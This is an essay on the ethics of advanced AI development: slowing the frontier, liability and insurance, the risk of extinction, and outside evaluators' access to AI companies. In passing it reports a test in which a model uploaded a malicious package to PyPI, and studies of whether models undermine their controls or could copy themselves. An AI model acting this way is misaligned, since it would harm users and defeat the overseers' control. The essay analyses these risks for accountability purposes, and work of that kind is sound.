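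*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and others signed later. It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. In terms of the control condition, the signatories want someone to develop a means of control that is currently missing.

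Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable, and that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and delay great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

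Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model is allowed to help build its successor. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says he recommends 60 to 90 days but Anthropic has adopted 14, which he says may increase. The report attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

A simple model shows what the wait would do. Suppose the next generation of AI takes six months to build, and each generation then halves the time needed for the one after it. The times are 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on, which add up to only 12 months however many generations there are. In reality, shortages of chips and electricity would break this pattern, but they might not break it early enough for people to keep up. A compulsory wait sets a limit even if building takes no time at all:

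| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|
| None | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | About 26 |
| 60 days | About 6 |
| 90 days | About 4 |

Anthropic's own rule would therefore stop a runaway process from finishing overnight, but would hardly give people time to understand each new model. Even 90 days would be of little use if nobody had a good test to run or the power to extend the wait. The limit also restricts the number of steps but not their size, and one very large step could be dangerous by itself.

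Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved over 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. This suggests that even a short delay can be useful, and that many of those weaknesses were present while the company trained earlier models.

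Critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes harm more likely but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Amodei acknowledges that opponents have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that would suit it and burden its rivals. Even if they are right about his motives, the rules might still be good, but Anthropic's stake in the rules is a strong reason for someone else to write and enforce them.

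Anthropic says that by leading the field it can induce other companies to copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that its lead also makes the others race harder, and that even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superhuman AI would require. If so, the company's efforts may improve control over each model while increasing the total risk.

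The problem resembles the poisoned lake, where someone had to be able to limit everyone's total releases. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that people in the industry increasingly expect to need a slowdown, but that any company would put itself at too great a disadvantage by slowing down alone. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) therefore calls on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties can verify, without waiting for governments. Verification matters because each company would gain by cheating if the others kept their word. An agreement among American companies would still leave out foreign developers, including those that publish their models' weights.

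The race to build advanced AI is a poor excuse for a company that can't control its own model. Even if another developer would have built the model, that developer would have failed the control condition too. The race is a better reason for governments to act, because they can bind all the companies in their own country at once and negotiate with other countries about companies elsewhere.

### Which harms could anyone repair?

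In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of books. The settlement covered nearly half a million books at roughly $3,000 each, and Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files. The Rio Times reported in November 2026 that the court had given final approval in July. This harm was about as easy to compensate as any that AI has caused, because books have prices, the court could identify most of the owners, and the company had the money. But the payment didn't amount to permission because, as in Nozick's example of the noisy factory, the authors lost the chance to refuse or bargain before the company took their books.

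| Harm | What could people do afterwards? | What would remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal copying of books | Pay the owners, delete the files | The lost chance to refuse |
| A break-in like the PyPI case | Clean the systems, change the passwords | Any private data that others had copied |
| A death to which a chatbot contributed | Support the family, change the product | The death |
| A pandemic started with AI's help | Treat survivors, develop a vaccine | Perhaps millions of deaths |
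| Permanent loss of human control | Nothing | Everything that depended on control |

Parents have already sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of their children. If a chatbot helped to cause a death, its maker can't undo the death and can only repair the damage around it. As with road deaths, the repair condition alone can't determine whether people may take such a risk. But a company with many millions of users should expect some of them to be at risk of suicide and prepare for this.

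A permanent loss of human control over AI would be a genuine loss in Hayenhjelm's sense. It would also be worse than most, because people repair other losses through courts, money, hospitals and governments. These all depend on people being in charge, so nobody could compensate humanity for losing control. A temporary loss of control, such as a developer losing control of one model for an afternoon before shutting it down, would be a serious accident, but the developer may be able to repair the harm.

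Experts disagree about the size of these risks, but many think they are far from negligible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With realistic safeguards, five were still above 10 percent and all 24 were above 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

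The survey's definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale. These harms differ greatly in whether they can meet the repair condition. Governments and insurers could in principle cover a loss of $100 billion, as they have after large natural disasters, but nobody could undo a million deaths. A developer using the survey to plan for repair would have to consider financial losses and deaths separately.

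### Who would pay?

People harmed by AI in the United States mostly have to rely on ordinary state law, which usually requires them to show that the company was careless or its product defective. The safety-framework laws in California and New York don't require developers to set aside money or carry insurance to compensate victims.

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims of a defective system don't have to prove that its maker was at fault. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The new directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some people harmed by a freely published model may have nobody to sue, even though its developer couldn't undo the publication. Makers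 can also usually escape liability for defects that the science of the time couldn't have revealed, which is a fair defence against a charge of carelessness but leaves the victim to bear the loss.

Amodei, as Mowshowitz quotes him, wants to keep existing liability alongside new safety rules, so that a company can't escape a claim just by obeying the rules. He would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. The repair condition is stricter, because it also applies when a careful company's model causes an accident that nobody could have prevented. The company still chose to run the risk, so on Adams's view of owning one's risks it should bear at least part of the loss.

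Insurance could provide the money, but many insurers are wary. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies. A few specialist insurers do sell cover for AI errors.

Besides the shortage of past claims, insurers worry that many customers may have losses at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never need more than about $20 million to pay them. If all the firms use the same AI model and a single fault would cause all of them to lose money, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe $1 billion. The average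 yearly payout is $10 million in both cases, but a small insurer could survive only the first.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make AI developers take into account disasters too large for anyone to insure. He would hold developers liable without proof of fault for certain harms from advanced AI, require them to carry insurance, and let courts award extra damages after near-disasters. The extra damages address the judgment-proof problem, because a court can collect them while the company and the court still exist.

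For example, suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident of the same kind, with $10 million in damage. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for the small accident, the developer's expected extra payment is 0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. The developer then has a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on preventing the disaster.

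To set the extra payment, a court would need to know the probability of a disaster that has never happened. At 1 in 10,000 the payment would be $1 billion, and at 1 in 100 it would be $100 billion. American courts also limit how far punitive damages can exceed the actual harm, so legislators would probably have to change the law. Companies might also stop looking for near-disasters if finding one could ruin them. Anthropic searched 481 million records after its first disclosures. A good law would encourage such searches by punishing a company more for failing to search than for what it found.

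Even if the sums were right, paying them would not meet the repair condition for a genuine loss, because the money would go to the victims of the small accident and nothing would repair the large one. Weil's proposal is better understood as a form of control, since it is meant to make developers more careful beforehand.

### If the sceptics are right

Many scholars think claims that AI could cause a catastrophe are poorly supported. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risks from AI. They found that papers often defined "artificial general intelligence" poorly, assumed that AI's abilities would keep accelerating, and gave precise probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. One paper suggested that language models could help reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent, while another concluded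 that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers considered what AI depends on, such as chips, money, electricity and politics. Bareis and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that resources and the laws of physics will eventually limit any path to better AI.

They also think dramatic warnings help AI companies by making their products look powerful, and distract from present problems, such as the concentration of power in a few companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

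The critics are right that the probabilities in this debate are much less reliable than they look, and that growth runs into limits. But an argument with gaps can still have a true conclusion. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, before the test incidents and before AI had visibly sped up AI research. The Straits Times reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That isn't an explosion, and Thorstad's limits may still prevent one, but some acceleration is already happening and developers have to plan for it.

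At the other extreme, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI because the risk of extinction is not zero and the harm would be irreversible. A non-zero risk is too low a standard, since one could say the same of almost any powerful technology. Hayenhjelm's condition requires people to prepare only for outcomes that are reasonably relevant. The disagreement is about whether a permanent loss of control has become reasonably relevant.

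If it hasn't, developers would have no duty to plan for it, and a wait of 60 to 90 days between models would be hard to justify on that ground. They would still have to isolate their tests, watch their agents, withdraw faulty models and be able to pay the people they harm, because the break-ins, the copying of books and the lawsuits over suicides have already happened. They would also have to consider the risks carefully before publishing weights, since a criminal can misuse a published model even if no AI ever seeks power. The sceptics' own concerns also support precautions, since a country whose hospitals and offices all depend on one company's model may find it very hard to change course.

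If a permanent loss of control is reasonably relevant, the conditions are much stricter. Nobody should run a serious risk of it without solid grounds for an exception, and the developer would need reliable ways to detect the danger and stop before it became irreversible. No company has shown that it has such methods. A developer whose own leaders believe the danger is real can't avoid these conditions by citing sceptics, because the forethought condition depends on what people have reason to believe when they act, and these companies have published their reasons.

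## Advanced AI: can its developers answer to those they put at risk?

Suppose a hospital's AI system advises a doctor to send a woman home, and she dies of a heart attack that night. Her family may ask why the system gave that advice, and why a company sold hospitals a system that could make such a mistake. Engineers can try to answer the first question by working out which parts of her record influenced the advice. The explanation condition concerns the second question, which the engineers' work won't answer because it is about a decision people made and what they knew at the time.

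The two questions are connected, because a company that doesn't know why its model behaves as it does will find it harder to show that it had good reason to trust the model. But it may still be able to point to results, as doctors could when they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A company could also understand its model perfectly and still have no good reason to sell it.

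### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers fear that when a learning machine does harm, nobody will be answerable for it. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we can't fairly hold the makers of such a machine responsible, because people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, and the makers can't predict what the machine will do once it has learned. The machine can't take their place, since it can't be blamed or make amends. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that it would be wrong to use a weapon if nobody could fairly answer for the deaths it caused.

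Matthias's argument is strongest when we want to blame somebody for one particular output. No engineer at Anthropic chose to have a model upload a malicious package to PyPI, but people did choose to run that test with the filters off, knowing that models can behave unpredictably. Unpredictability that developers know about at T1 is part of what they have to justify, so "we couldn't have predicted it" is a poor answer from anyone who knew that when they released the system. Sparrow's conclusion fits the explanation condition well. If developers can foresee a responsibility gap, they shouldn't go ahead until somebody has agreed to answer for what happens.

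Answerability can also fail in a more ordinary way, when several organisations are involved. One company trains the model, another adapts it for medicine, the hospital decides how doctors should use it, and each tells the patient's family to ask the others. Each can still answer for its own decision, and they can agree before the launch who will reply to the family.

### The taxi and the bridge

Olle Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) opens with a thought experiment. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. You of course say no, because the jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car.

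Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release a model called GPT-5. He thinks three differences make Altman's case worse. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI model will lead to catastrophe. The possible loss is eight billion lives instead of four. The third difference is that Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask.

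The last difference clearly counts against Altman, but the other two are less clear. The chance might be higher than 1 percent, but it might also be much lower, and the possible benefits of AI are far greater than five minutes saved. A closer comparison would be a taxi in which one passenger is having a heart attack. Jumping the bridge might then be a good gamble for him, though the driver would still have to ask the others. Häggström deals with the unknown probability by requiring developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. This seems fair, since they create the risk and know the most about it.

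OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's essay, and no global catastrophe followed. This doesn't show that the decision to release it was right, just as the engineer's decision not to reinforce her bridge wasn't shown to be right by the bridge staying up.

### How much risk of extinction is tolerable?

Some risks of catastrophe are too small to worry about. Häggström remarks that he may start a chain of events that ends in disaster whenever he crosses a street. The difficulty is deciding how small a risk must be to ignore it.

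In February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI that year, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström treats the figure as the risk of extinction at which Aaronson would want to halt AI development, which is a little broader than what Aaronson wrote. On either reading, the 2 percent covers AI development as a whole, since no single model will answer all of those questions.

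Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases would be 1 − 0.98^n:

| Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the combined risk passes one half at the 35th release, and the leading companies together could reach 35 releases quite quickly. To keep the combined risk at 2 percent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

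The risks are probably not independent. Suppose the only danger is that today's safety methods fail on very capable models, and the chance of that is 2 percent. Then all 35 releases share the same 2 percent risk, and the total stays near 2 percent. But later models are more capable, so each may be more dangerous than the one before. The table therefore only illustrates how risk can add up across releases, and the real total could be higher or lower. Someone still has to track the total across all companies. If five companies each allowed themselves a 2 percent risk over their whole history, and those risks were independent, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.98^5, or almost 10 percent.

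Häggström declines to name the highest risk he would accept. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, but he doesn't think this alone settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious puzzles. He says his limit is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages, though many experts would put it lower. His argument rests mostly on the weaker claim that no developer has shown the risk to be small.

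Even a well-chosen Faust parameter describes only how much risk the person who chose it would accept. A passenger who would accept a 2 percent risk to see what is across the bridge can't accept that risk for everyone else in the car.

### Checking whether the atmosphere would burn

People have considered risking everyone's life before. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. Most thought it wouldn't, and Häggström recounts that three of them looked into it more closely and found it very unlikely. Their 1946 report ends by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project had tested its first bomb in July 1945, so those who approved the test had the physicists' calculations but can't have read that recommendation.

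Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and released it despite also concluding that more research was needed.

The physicists were in some ways better placed to answer than AI developers are. They could calculate from measured quantities whether the particular reaction they feared would sustain itself. Nobody has comparable equations for what a new model will do. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, though the physicist Hans Bethe denied that there had ever been such a chance. Aaronson's 2 percent is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit. But OpenAI did better in one respect, because it published its doubts, while the bomb was secret and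 almost nobody at risk could ask about it.

### The answers developers give

The heads of the leading companies have acknowledged the danger, so they can't plead ignorance. Häggström recalls that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both signed a statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI. They therefore need a justification for going ahead, and there are four common candidates.

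| Answer | Is it a justification or an excuse? | What would the developer have to show? |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits are great | A justification | People at risk will share them, and there is no safer way to get them |
| Delay costs lives too | A justification | Waiting would not make AI enough safer |
| Rivals would do it anyway | Neither, by itself | Stopping would change nothing |
| Safer developers should lead | A justification, if true | The developer is safer, and joining the race lowers the total risk |

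**The benefits.** Aaronson appeals to the benefits with unusual frankness. He is curious, and a machine clever enough to be frightening might also prove our hardest theorems and explain what came before the Big Bang. He also expects climate change, war and threats to democracy to go badly without help, and wants to see whether AI can provide it.

The strongest version of this argument is that almost everyone alive would gain, including people who never use AI, because a cure for a disease helps them too. That could satisfy someone who is harmed, much as "you drank the water it supplied" is a fair start to an answer for people living below a dam. It works less well for a person who has lost their livelihood to AI and can't afford the cure. If a company earns most of its revenue from chatbots and coding tools, it also has to explain why cures for disease justify the risk of building those products.

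The people at risk must also have reason to want the benefits. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many influential people in AI hold, or lean towards, the view that we should maximise the total happiness of all sentient beings. If AIs could be much happier than humans and far more numerous, that view could favour a future with few humans or none. The essay cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. This is one person's guess, and much of the essay's other evidence is about who lived together or married, which proves little about anyone's reasons for releasing a model. But the essay is right that a happier universe would not justify a person's death to that person.

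Aaronson compares opponents of AI with the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were saving the world. He argues that these activists made nuclear power slow and expensive to build, which increased our dependence on fossil fuels and helped to cause the climate crisis. People who reject a technology may also owe an explanation to those it would have helped.

Developers could answer that delay would also cause deaths, and this could be a very good answer. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, delaying it by a year would mean 10 million more deaths. But with about 8 billion people alive, each 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the risk by more than 0.125 percentage points. Whether it did would depend on how people used the year. If safety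 researchers learned how to detect a dangerous model, the delay could be well worth those deaths. If everybody merely started again twelve months later, the delay would have caused those deaths without lowering the risk.

The figure of 10 million is invented, and a developer who relies on this answer needs a real estimate. That estimate should include only what the next model would add, because hospitals can keep using the models they already have. The answer will also persuade some people more than others. Someone dying of cancer may want developers to hurry, while the parents of a healthy child may prefer to wait.

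The strongest argument developers can make by pointing to their rivals is that stopping would protect nobody. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model a few months later, the people harmed would have been just as badly off even if the developer had stopped.

In Gardner's terms, a justification needs an undefeated reason in favour of the act, and "somebody else would have done it" is only a claim that the act makes no difference. A thief could say the same about taking an unlocked bicycle from outside a station, and the theft would still be unjustified. It is also a weak excuse. We excuse people who act under threat, but losing customers isn't comparable to a threat to one's life, and a company that plans to cite the pressure of competition has had plenty of time to avoid it.

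Developers who answer that their rivals would go ahead anyway also need evidence for this, which is hard to get when each company is watching the others to see what they will do. Häggström stresses that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it, and compares the companies to players who always betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma. He also responds to the claim that China will build advanced AI anyway, arguing that Chinese leaders probably don't want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do.

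Some people say that nobody can stop AI. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, describes a Swedish editor who listed the political and commercial obstacles to slowing down and concluded that it was too late to change course. Häggström accepts that the obstacles exist but replies that hardly anyone has tried to remove them. He objects to eight billion people being put in danger because a few thousand developers in northern California won't restrain themselves. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, so people can still decide not to build one.

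**The safer leader.** Here a company admits the danger and says that it joined the race to reduce it. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, people would be better off if the most careful developer built it first. Unlike the previous answer, this one gives a reason in favour of the act. Somebody harmed could accept the reason that the company couldn't prevent the risk but made theirs smaller.

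Whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by competing with a careless one depends on its chance of winning and how much the race increases the risk from each company. Suppose the careless company working alone would create a 5 percent risk, while the careful company could do the same work with a 2 percent risk. If they race, both cut corners, and the risks rise to 7 percent if the careless company wins and 3 percent if the careful one does. If each has an even chance of winning, the total risk is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 percent, the same as if the careless company had worked alone. In this example, joining the race reduces the risk if the careful company is more likely to win than lose, and increases it if the careful company is more likely to lose.

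The industry's history is discouraging. According to Häggström, DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. People who distrusted DeepMind helped to found OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company added a competitor, and at most one of the four can be the safest. A company that gives this answer should let outsiders compare its safety with its rivals', and should say in advance what would make it quit the race.

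An AI company's employee may have a better answer to critics than the company does. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalls friends asking how he could defend OpenAI's existence after it had drawn Google into a race. He often replied that his job was to make its products safer. That is a fair defense of his own work, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI started the race.

### Who can check the answers?

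Most people can't tell whether any of these answers is true, because the companies hold the evidence. Developers now publish risk reports, which set out what they know about a model's dangers and why they consider those dangers acceptable. Each report is a dated record from T1, but the company chooses what to put in it.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The evaluation group METR calculated from one of the private figures that this estimate was 1.97. Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. The public statement was defensible, but it expressed more certainty than the company had.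 The public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside reviews can also improve a developer's account of its risks. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

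In October, Anthropic went further and let six METR employees work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be "publicly accountable" but can't publish everything, since some information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what follows from it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that reports from newer evaluators need Anthropic's approval.

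METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers know roughly what is missing, but have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

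A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, because the missing details are commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that Anthropic's reasoning added to fears that AI companies put competition before public safety, and asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the details, since a faster race would endanger everyone, but that reason is much weaker for withholding them from a committee that has offered to keep them secret, unless Anthropic expects a leak.

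OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

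Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that nobody gets to read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. These limits matter because employees often know about a problem before it reaches a report. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil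 the pledge. Apollo Research did secure the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, which should make it harder for anyone to present a narrow inspection as a thorough one.

The larger weakness is that the companies decide who inspects them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said that evaluators should be free of "editorial control". To judge the risk, an outsider may also need information that a company regards as a trade secret. A company can also refuse to be inspected. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

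Even an evaluator with full access could do only part of holding a developer answerable. METR can establish how fast Anthropic's research is moving and whether a threshold has been crossed, but it can't supply Anthropic's reason for continuing or decide for everyone else whether that reason is good enough. The people at risk also need a say in who does the checking, and somebody with the power to stop a project if the developer's reason isn't good enough.

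### What would public agreement prove?

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. A year earlier, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised, had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The 2015 statement on gene editing set similar conditions.

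The poll shows that American developers can't claim public support, but it shows less about what they should do. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, schoolwork or extinction, and may still oppose a ban. Americans also make up only about 4 percent of the people a global catastrophe would kill.

Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and he observes that there have been none. He doesn't ask for every individual's consent. Aaronson replies to the question of who gave AI companies the right to release their models by asking who gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, electricity and the car. Nobody voted on those, but their inventors weren't telling the public that the inventions might kill everyone, and the history of leaded petrol suggests that people should have asked more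 questions about cars.

If voters agreed, developers could tell someone harmed that the public had known of the risk and could have refused it. That matters a great deal, because it is the one thing the taxi driver offered that AI developers haven't. The voters' agreement wouldn't show that the risk was small, which is why the Statement on Superintelligence also calls for scientific agreement. It also wouldn't show that the decision was fair to those who were outvoted, or to people in countries that had no vote. It would mean little if the companies had withheld the evidence that voters needed.

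### Should present harms come first?

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, thinks the discussion of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that talk of superintelligence treats one possible future as inevitable and that probabilities of extinction are experts' opinions presented as measurements. Its other main objection is that multiplying even a small chance of extinction by countless future generations makes it outweigh any present injustice.

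They also point out that worrying about extinction costs a company little, because profits continue if AI stays under control and won't matter if everyone is dead. But answering to a job applicant whom a biased system rejected, or to a town that has to share its water with a data centre, costs money now.

The complaint about future generations holds against some writers, but not against Häggström, who calls future people "an impractical detour" because the eight billion alive today are reason enough. The explanation condition doesn't depend on adding up lives either, since the rejected applicant is owed an answer no matter what else might happen or how many future people are at stake. AlgorithmWatch and Häggström agree on inevitability, as both insist that people can still choose which AI systems to build.

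There is a good case for starting with present harms, because the people affected can already say what went wrong, and courts and journalists can test what the company tells them. Loi and colleagues also suggest that violations of rights can weaken democracies, which may then be unable to cooperate against larger dangers. They admit that their related claim, that researchers neglect such indirect routes to disaster, needs more evidence. But it would be a mistake to put off considering other harms until the present ones are dealt with. A company can correct a biased hiring system after the first complaints and answer to the applicants it rejected. If it permanently loses control of a model, it may have no later chance to answer to anyone, so it has to prepare its reasons for taking the risk, and let others examine them, before it trains the model.
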